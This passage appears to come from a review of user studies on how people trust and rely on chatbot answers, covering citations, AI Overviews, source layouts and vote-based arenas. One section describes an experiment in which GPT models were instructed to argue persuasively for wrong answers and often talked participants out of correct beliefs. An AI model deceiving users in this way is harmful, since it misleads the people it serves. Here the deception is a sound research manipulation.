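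Their best-known finding is that even invalid links raise trust, but in seven of the nine answers they replaced only one link, using a broken link in five answers and an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. One broken link evidently does little harm. For the irrelevant pages, the margin of error was about 0.13 points either way, which is more than the whole increase in trust from having links. The experiment therefore can't show whether an answer would gain as much trust if all its links were bad.

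More worryingly, links raised trust in an answer that was unintentionally wrong. The AI's answer about how governments fight inflation included higher spending and tax cuts, which are ways to fight deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so anyone who opened the article would have seen the mismatch in its title.

The highlighting marked statements in green if Google found similar content online, and in orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the version with both colours hardly changed trust, and the orange-only version caused nearly all of the average drop. Lower trust may well have been the right response, since the researchers had put orange on claims they found conflicting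 evidence for.

People with a college degree trusted the AI answers more than people without one, but links raised trust more among those without a degree. The explanation of AI search, adapted from Google's description, also made people without a degree more willing to share the answers, though it had no effect on average. Education can't be randomly assigned, so these differences may reflect something else, such as experience with AI.

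### Citations that few people checked

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their choice. Depending on their group, they received answers with zero, one or five citations. The software found the citations by searching Google for the text of the finished answers, so the answers were not based on them. For some participants, it replaced these citations with random web addresses taken from other people's questions.

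On a 10-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. They estimate that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, which is a gain of about 0.13. They report no test of whether that gain, across all answers, differs from zero.

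The citations themselves probably did not cause the 0.27-point difference in average trust between answers with valid citations and answers with random ones. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants saw the web address only if they rested the pointer on it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. In the other 90%, random citations looked exactly like valid ones. To produce the overall difference, random citations would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points whenever someone checked them. That is implausible, since the answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55 out of 10.

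The cause is more likely to be chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The same weakness affects the comparison between citations and no citations, but that result is consistent with the much larger experiment by Li and Aral. This comparison mostly measured how people react to seeing a number beside an answer, because so few participants looked at the addresses.

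Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked, but people have more reason to check an answer they already doubt, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues predicted the pattern from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. They found no drop in ratings for the next few answers, though one might expect a drop if checking damaged trust, especially after a random citation. Some checks may also have been accidental, since a row of five citation numbers is easier to touch by mistake than a single number. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 rested the pointer on one at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. To measure how checking affects trust, researchers would have to decide at random who opens a citation.

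### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both what people did with an answer and what they thought of it. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the correct answer is no). Participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. Its responses included links to three real web pages, an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), both, or neither.

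The second and third columns of the table show how often participants gave the same final answer as Theta. The last two columns show average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, when Theta was wrong.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence in own final answer | Theta's answer seemed well justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
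| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

The third column directly measures the acceptance rate in the earlier formula for misled users. When answers had no explanation, adding sources lowered that rate by 10 percentage points. Sources also seemed to make people accept more of the right answers, though the increase was not statistically significant by itself. Explanations made people accept more answers whether Theta was right or wrong.

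The acceptance rates are high partly because the questions were hard. The researchers took them from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly. The right answers therefore sounded less likely than the wrong ones, so participants who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

Explanations can still be worth having. Adding one to a response with sources raised participants' accuracy from 73.4% to 79.9% when Theta was right and lowered it from 31.8% to 23.1% when Theta was wrong. If these rates stayed the same however often a chatbot was right, adding explanations would increase people's overall accuracy when the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time, though people would also accept more of its errors.

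Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, so some of the gap may be due to the questions.

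Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened at least one gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Those who clicked still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, although the pages were generally accurate.

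### Why the results seem to conflict

The first two experiments suggest that links make people more trusting, largely regardless of where the links lead, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Distinguishing trust from reliance explains part of this conflict, because the same participants showed both patterns. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources made participants less likely to accept it, but also made them see it as better justified and feel more confident in their own final answers. If the researchers had collected only ratings, their results would have looked much like those of Li and Aral.

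Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, since a person who reads a good source and corrects the answer has reason to be more confident. But more than two-thirds still accepted the wrong answer, and the averages don't show whether confidence rose among them or among those who corrected it.

Trust can also fall without a clear change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change. Still, a lower trust score is not good evidence that people have become more careful.

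The difference between trust and reliance can't be the whole explanation, because ratings of wrong answers can also fall sharply. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. A third of the people saw only the statements, a third also saw the code behind them and its results, and a third saw citations that displayed each step of the calculation in plain form.

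| What participants saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its results | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations to the steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The display marked the errors in red for citations, which gave them an unfair advantage, so the results for code are more informative. People who saw the code, without any such marking, still rated the wrong statements much lower than people who saw only the statements. All of the participants did work related to data analysis, so code might help other users less. Participants also had the evidence on the screen already and didn't need to open a link.

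Whether people see evidence that contradicts the answer seems to matter most. Kim and colleagues used mostly accurate sources, so participants could check them and see when Theta was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. The broken or irrelevant links that Li and Aral added couldn't contradict an answer. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants who looked at a citation saw only a web address.

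People therefore need to be able to open a source for this kind of correction to happen, but that isn't enough, since they could also open the links in the experiment by Li and Aral. *When Should I Trust This?* tested sources that nobody could open. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which for some of them included source icons. The icons didn't significantly change trust compared with a plain answer. This doesn't contradict the small gain from links in the earlier experiment, because the two groups being compared had only about 500 people each, too few to detect such a small effect reliably.

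The type of question probably affects how much links raise trust. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that showing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, participants largely ignored the sources. This could help explain why Li and Aral, who asked mostly about policy, found such a small average effect. Links significantly raised trust on only three of their nine topics: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. But links had no significant effect on trust in the answer about vaccine schedules, even though that question is highly factual. The type of question also doesn't explain why sources would make people reject wrong answers in particular.

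A better test would give people right and wrong answers, each with a page that supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and measure both trust and reliance. The most important case is a wrong answer with a page that supports it, like the museum's outdated page. Kim and colleagues did not test this, so their result is close to a best case for sources. Some of the citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment may have been of this kind, because searching for the text of a wrong answer can easily turn up a page with the same mistake, but they did not record which answers were wrong.

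### Longer use and real consequences

These experiments lasted less than half an hour, and people's habits may change with longer use, as they seemed to even over the nine answers that participants read in Li and Aral's experiment. People who saw links spent more time than the other groups on the first three answers, but the difference then shrank, perhaps because they stopped looking at the links. Ding and colleagues found no such decline over ten questions, possibly because people who ask their own questions stay more interested in the answers.

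In *When Should I Trust This?*, participants rated a chatbot's answer and then learned whether it was correct. Among those who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust then fell by 1.42 points on a 5-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Source icons and confidence labels no longer affected trust. Over months of use, discovering a few errors might therefore affect trust more than links do. But a user who never discovers the errors might trust the chatbot more and more.

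The participants also lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. Li and Aral paid everyone $2.40 and Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, regardless of how they judged the answers. One answer in *When Should I Trust This?* gave the starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol as 500 mg twice a day, when the correct dose was 100 mg. Participants trusted the medical answers less than those about gardening or mathematics, but they didn't have to act on any of them. Across all three subjects, they rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 and 3.78 out of 5). Someone with a real prescription might check more carefully, or be too worried to think clearly.

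Even a small change in setting can alter how often people check sources. Before their main experiment, which was online, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. They opened sources in 64% of the cases where sources were available, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched by a researcher over a video call probably makes people more diligent, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often people open links in everyday use.

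## Experiments on whether users catch wrong answers

When Kim and colleagues planted wrong answers, most of the linked pages were accurate, so a person who opened one could see the mistake. Errors are harder to catch on the open web, where another page may contain the same mistake.

### Answers that people were free to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already shown. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4.1 with web search, answered three of each person's questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could ask it for more information, press a button that opened Google results, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

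In one question, participants had to name the first non-primate animals shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study. About half the participants saw the chatbot answer "Asian elephants", which passed a similar test in 2006. The elephant study became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. Someone who searched for elephants and mirrors could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot and stop there. Other pages name magpies, from a 2008 study. To catch the error, a participant had to find the dolphin study and compare the dates.

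The other questions could mislead users in a similar way, because Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 13% consulted nothing at all, not even the chatbot. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary pages, and one wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". People checked right and wrong answers about equally often, so wrong answers evidently didn't look suspicious enough to prompt a search.

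Hardly any participants used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. The search button may have drawn people away from the links. Still, this weakens the argument that links protect users, since even those who checked answers mostly did so in other ways.

### Too much reliance and too little

Participants caught some errors. The odds that they chose the chatbot's answer were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. (Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance.) But the attitudes that helped people reject wrong answers often made them reject right ones too. The table shows how the odds of answering correctly changed for a participant who scored one standard deviation above average on each measure.

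| Higher score on | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 times the odds | 0.7 times |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 times | 0.6 times |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Knowledge of AI terms | No clear effect | 1.5 times |

Trusting participants relied on the chatbot too much, and sceptical ones relied on it too little. Familiarity with the topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because they had also heard of the famous elephant study.

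The effect of perceived difficulty is the largest but the hardest to interpret, because participants rated difficulty after answering. Someone who had just found a page contradicting the chatbot would naturally rate the question as hard for the chatbot. Knowledge of AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", was the only one of these measures that helped people catch errors without clearly making them do worse when the chatbot was right. People who knew the terms didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

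Yazan and colleagues also randomly gave some participants a warm chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but otherwise gave the same answers. Under their statistical model, an otherwise average participant would have about a 35% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and a 53% chance from the warm one. Warmth's estimated effect on accepting right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance, so the evidence is thin for their conclusion that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. It is more likely that warmth makes people readier to accept answers in general, which does harm only when the answer is wrong. Just seven participants mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided what to trust.

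### Asking another AI or searching the web

People who more often consulted other AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, got more answers right. Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest checking a chatbot's answer with another AI.

Two of their results call for caution. First, a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AI tools more than they usually did, so the overall pattern may reflect what kind of person uses several tools rather than what the tools contribute. Second, the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. Consulting another AI seems to have reassured people about right answers without clearly helping them catch wrong ones.

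Web search probably failed to help because search results conflict on the questions used. According to Yazan and colleagues, participants thought a single page that agreed with the chatbot was enough to confirm its answer. People who are stuck on a question may also open more pages, which would hide any benefit from searching. Searching should work better for questions that one up-to-date official page can answer, such as a museum's opening hours.

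One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was listed as 2009, for France, and the chatbot's answer of 2000, for Estonia, was counted as wrong. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that 2000 would be right under a slightly different reading of the question, so it seems harsh to count everyone who chose it as having relied too much on the chatbot. Most people also abandoned the survey when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

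### AI search compared with ordinary search

Everyone in that experiment saw a chatbot's answer, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared people who researched products with an AI tool and people who used an ordinary search engine.

The first version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), describes how ninety Americans imagined running a delivery service in a city and chose between two SUVs five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. The search engine returned links from Bing. The AI tool was GPT-3.5 with instructions to find facts about vehicles and do the arithmetic, apparently without searching the web.

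People with the AI tool finished faster and were more satisfied. They made fewer but more complex queries, since they could ask which of two cars had the better ratio instead of looking up each measurement. When the tool's information was reliable, they chose about as accurately as people with the search engine. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Kaiser and colleagues, in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but did no worse.

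The fifth choice included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task called for the cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the AI tool often gave the figure with the seats up, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. Spatharioti and colleagues found that people relied too much on the wrong figure. The error is easy to miss because the figure is a real measurement of the right car, only with the seats up. A page listing both measurements would have exposed it. The 4Runner also came last, after participants had used the tool for four other choices.

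In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting showed some participants which information in the AI's answers might be wrong, based on the model's confidence. These participants spotted wrong information substantially more often and made better decisions, while most other measures stayed the same. The highlighting that Li and Aral tested lowered trust, but their experiment couldn't show whether people's decisions improved. Confidence highlighting can only help if the model is less confident about the statements it gets wrong. It would probably miss an error that the model copied from an outdated page.

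### Whether people learn that a model is unreliable

People often use the same chatbot for months, so they might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the Earth or a billiard ball would be smoother if they were the same size.

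Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

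The advisers were GPT-4.5 and, in the last experiment, GPT-5. They could not retrieve documents and cited no pages. Jones and colleagues told them which answer to defend and instructed them to be as persuasive as possible, while participants were not supposed to look anything up. Applying the results to chatbots that cite sources is therefore an inference. Chatbot errors in ordinary use are mostly accidental, and users can open a link to check the answer, but a link may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

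The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative. For the fifth question, each student got the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Every adviser argued for the wrong answer to it, including those with a perfect record. Some students saw only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is [wrong answer]". The table shows the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

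| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right, hint | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong, hint | 6% | 16% |

Students learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong if they received feedback. Without feedback, the same kind of adviser persuaded 48% of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. The difference between 48% and 38% is not statistically significant, so the result shows that students failed to recognise a bad adviser, not that they preferred one.

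Feedback also had a drawback, because the students who had seen the adviser prove right four times were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but it makes people more likely to miss a rare mistake. The same may be true of people who use a chatbot that is nearly always right. Similarly, Lijo's model predicts that workers check less as AI improves.

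The first two experiments used a question participants were unsure about. With feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of them and the unhelpful one 61%. Without feedback, the rates were 90% and 89%. Participants with feedback rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it, another case in which reliance did not match trust.

People could sometimes detect false claims, but mainly when they were already confident of their answer. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that for people who were 90% sure, the models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was only about one point. This is discouraging because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. Participants who got no feedback were no warier of the adviser later,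 even when they had resisted its false claims in early conversations. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting false claims, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

The fourth experiment compared models with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. People chose the answer their adviser defended 83% of the time when the adviser was a model and 65% when it was a human. On the last question, they chose it 90% of the time if the model had a perfect record and 55% if its record was mixed. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often explained even correct answers badly, so being right improved their reputation less.

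How well this applies to everyday use depends on how often people find out that a chatbot was wrong. A user who is told that a closed museum is open will find out on arrival, but may never discover a wrong date in an answer about history. The participants also had only five short conversations in one sitting and no financial reason to be right. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work for a year would have more chances to notice its mistakes and stronger reasons to look for them.

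### Different ways of showing sources

Designers have tried to help users catch wrong answers by changing what appears beside each answer. These changes can make users more cautious, so they accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, or more trusting, so they accept more of both. A change makes users better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept.

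Łajewska and Balog showed 21 people pairs of answers and asked which one they trusted more, first without an explanation and then with one. In each pair, the better answer drew on relevant passages, while the weaker one came from the model's training alone or covered only part of the topic. The explanations described these differences truthfully. For example, a weaker answer might carry a note that it had "no traceable origin".

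People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons when shown links from each statement to its source, in 23 when shown a list of supporting passages, and in 19 when shown a note about missing aspects of the topic.

The explanations therefore made people better at picking the better-sourced answer. But a better-sourced answer isn't necessarily true, and the notes almost directly indicated which one to choose. Participants still did not choose it in 135 of the 300 comparisons, sometimes because the weaker answer was clearer or more practical. Six people made 180 of the comparisons, so the results depend heavily on their habits. A real product would also have to detect which of its answers lacked support before adding such a note.

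In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) changed only the position of the sources. They asked 372 people to use a chatbot that searched the web to help them write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. The sources appeared in a list that users had to open, on cards that popped up under the pointer, at the foot of each response, or in a sidebar next to the sentences that cited them.

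The design changed how people used the sources. They hovered over source cards about 33 times on average with the sidebar and 5 times with the closed list. But people with the closed list spent the most time reading the sources themselves, 69 seconds compared with 52 for the sidebar and 23 for the pop-up cards.

None of the designs significantly changed trust. An AI graded the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored higher than those written with the closed list when the chatbot had given many citations, but lower when it had given few. The estimated scores were equal at very roughly 18 citations over the whole conversation, and the average participant saw about 26. The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show whether any design helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Everyone also had to cite at least four sources, which probably made them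 pay more attention to sources than they otherwise would.

### Passages, explanations and counterarguments

Two other experiments did plant wrong answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge claims that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the claims were wrong. For an article on the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct claim was that leaving food out for predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong version was that breeding success had risen 35% and predator sightings had fallen 70%. Participants could check each claim against the whole article, three passages that software had picked from it, or another AI's explanation.

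In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could check them only by reading the explanation, if they got one. They earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement. The acceptance rates below follow from the overall scores in the two papers.

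| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | The whole article | 91% | 26% |
| | Three passages | 84% | 19% |
| | An AI explanation | 98% | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| | The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| | An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

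People shown the passages were more cautious than people who had the whole article, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 7 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and 7 points fewer of the right ones. They were also faster, taking 33 seconds on average to make a correct judgement instead of 46.

People were faster still with the AI explanations, at 25 seconds, but the explanations made them more trusting and much worse at catching errors. Their average rating of trust in the AI that had extracted the facts was 5.4 out of 7 with explanations and 4.1 with the whole article. Overall accuracy does not show this problem clearly, because most of the answers were right and people who accept nearly everything do well on those. It was 81% with explanations and 86% with the whole article, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the acceptance rates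 stayed the same, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than the whole article once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time, although people would still accept more than twice as many of its errors.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as where a study took place, but people with the whole article were significantly more accurate on lists and summaries than people with the AI explanation.

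This experiment probably made AI explanations look less helpful than they generally are. Irons and colleagues instructed the explaining model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. A model actually asked to check the answers would presumably have exposed more errors. Still, chatbots often explain answers they have already given, and those explanations can be just as one-sided.

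Showing users arguments for and against an answer comes closest to what they need. People who read both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Seeing the model's full reasoning widened the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by about as much, but people accepted many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. Reading a one-sided argument also made people more trusting.

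The evidence for two-sided arguments is weak. The share of correct judgements rose from 53.8% to 60.4% with them, which is about 13 more correct judgements out of 200 and could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which several measures reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. Two-sided arguments also take longer to read, and participants who could earn a bonus may have been more willing to read them than someone checking a museum's closing time.

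## What clicks, votes and surveys show about everyday use

Everyday users aren't paid to judge a chatbot's answers, but researchers can record what they click, ask them to vote for one of two answers, or survey them. Clicks show what people did but not why. Researchers can ask for reasons in a survey, but the answers depend on people's memory and honesty.

### Clicks on Google's results

In March 2025, 900 US adults let software record the web pages they visited. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to show what people did right after each of 91,121 visits to a page of Google results. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

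| Next action | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | About 65% | About 69% |

The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks only on the first three sources in each overview, the most that Google highlighted on a desktop screen. They also collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and some overviews had probably changed by then. But even if the true rate were several times higher, clicks on cited sources would still be rare.

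Google shows overviews more often for long searches and questions, so the other differences don't prove that overviews stop people from clicking. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for the form of the search and each person's habits. With an overview, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were about half as high for very short searches and about 0.6 times as high for ten-word searches. The odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high with an overview, but only about 1.2 times as high for searches that began with a question word. People often ended their session after these question searches even without an overview, so the raw gap between 26% and 16% partly reflects the kind of search.

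People also differed greatly in how likely they were to click a result. Someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds. These habits may have changed since March 2025, because Google now shows overviews for many more searches.

### What a missing click can mean

Someone who reads "5 p.m." in an overview and closes the browser may have trusted the answer more than it deserved, or may have found what they needed.

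They may also have decided that a mistake wouldn't matter much. Suppose that opening a source takes one minute and always exposes an error, and that one overview in ten is wrong. Checking then saves time only if a wrong answer would waste more than ten minutes. An error that leads to a wasted museum trip would do that, but an error about who won an Oscar usually wouldn't.

Some people probably checked answers in ways the table doesn't show. A person who typed the museum's web address would count as going to another site. Chapekis and colleagues treated a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, so a person who phoned the museum would count as having stopped. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many participants checked answers, but hardly any used the chatbot's own links.

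To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which overviews were wrong and how much was at stake. If people clicked more often when an overview was wrong, or when the subject was a medicine rather than a film, their low average click rate might reflect a sensible use of time. But Yazan and colleagues' participants didn't focus their checks on the errors.

Links can't protect people who don't open them, whatever the reason. In the earlier example with four conditions for a successful check, the chance of success falls from 41% to about 0.5% if users open the page only 1% of the time.

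A small study of chatbots also found that users did little checking. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge how accurate the answers were. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when they used Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy. The students' satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

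The students were told to evaluate the answers, which should have made them check more than usual. But some questions were about topics like why leaves change colour, and the students had little to lose by being wrong. Twelve people are too few to support a general rate, though participants in the larger experiment by Ding and colleagues also looked at the addresses behind only about a tenth of the answers with citations.

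### Votes for one answer over another

Votes show which of two answers people prefer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where anyone can ask two unnamed chatbots with web search the same question and vote for the better answer. The site collected more than 12,000 votes between 18 March and 8 May 2025, on questions in about 70 languages.

To find out which features win votes, Miroyan and colleagues used a standard formula for contests between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model:

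P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βd))

Here a and b are the general strengths of chatbots A and B, and d is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale. The coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning, with zero meaning no association. If the chatbots are equally strong and A is one unit ahead on a feature with a coefficient of 0.29, A has a 57% chance of winning.

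*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to questions about scientific literature. It began with 102 researchers, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The site collected 20,832 votes in total.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
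| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, an answer with a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations also has a 57% chance of winning, so irrelevant citations are linked to winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. In SciArena, a one-unit lead in supporting citations is linked to a 54% chance of winning, and the same lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations to a 46% chance. The two sites may have scaled these features differently, so the fact that irrelevant citations are linked to winning on one site and losing on the other is more informative than the exact percentages.

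The Search Arena result is based on only about 800 conversations in which a language model labelled the citations, far fewer than the total number of votes. It is also a correlation. Longer answers tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters liked longer answers, so length may explain part of both coefficients. For some of the citations labelled "irrelevant", the claim differed only subtly from the cited page, which a voter could easily overlook even after opening the link.

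The votes also reflect much more than accuracy. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a specific fact. Answers that cited Wikipedia won less often, while those that cited social media won more often. These votes may be reasonable, since an encyclopedia article may be too broad or too old to answer a question about last night's match.

People sometimes prefer answers based on search even when they can't see the links. Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a site for general conversation, with citations hidden. Over 544 votes, neither version was significantly ahead overall, but people preferred the version with search for factual questions.

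### Whether expertise or the task explains the difference

Search Arena and SciArena differ both in who votes and in what they ask. Search Arena allows a partial test of whether the task explains the different results, because the public used it for many kinds of task. The number of citations had its largest effect on votes when people wanted analysis and no significant effect when they wanted practical guidance, so the task matters. But analysis is probably the closest of these tasks to what researchers ask on SciArena, where the number of citations hardly mattered. If the task alone explained the difference between the sites, the number of citations should have mattered least to Search Arena's voters when they wanted analysis. This suggests that who votes also matters, although the evidence concerns how many citations an answer has and not whether they support it.

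The difference may also come partly from how the sites find sources. On Search Arena, each chatbot does its own search, so one that cites more sources may have found more information. On SciArena, both chatbots receive the same 30 passages, so extra citations are a weaker sign of quality. This could explain why the number of citations matters less on SciArena, but it doesn't easily explain why irrelevant or contradicting citations count against an answer.

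*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes and added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a similar dataset with PhD-level judges. It separated the number of citations from their variety. On its measure of variety, four citations to four different papers score 2, and four to the same paper score 0.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in chance of winning, SciArena | Change in chance of winning, ResearchQA |
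|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 points |

The negative result for the number of citations seems to contradict the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues held variety constant, along with the answer's length and content. An extra citation that adds no variety often repeats a paper the answer has already cited.

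A mismatch here means a citation number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or an entry in the list has no number in the text. A judge can see this without opening any source, so the penalty for mismatches doesn't show that experts check what the sources say.

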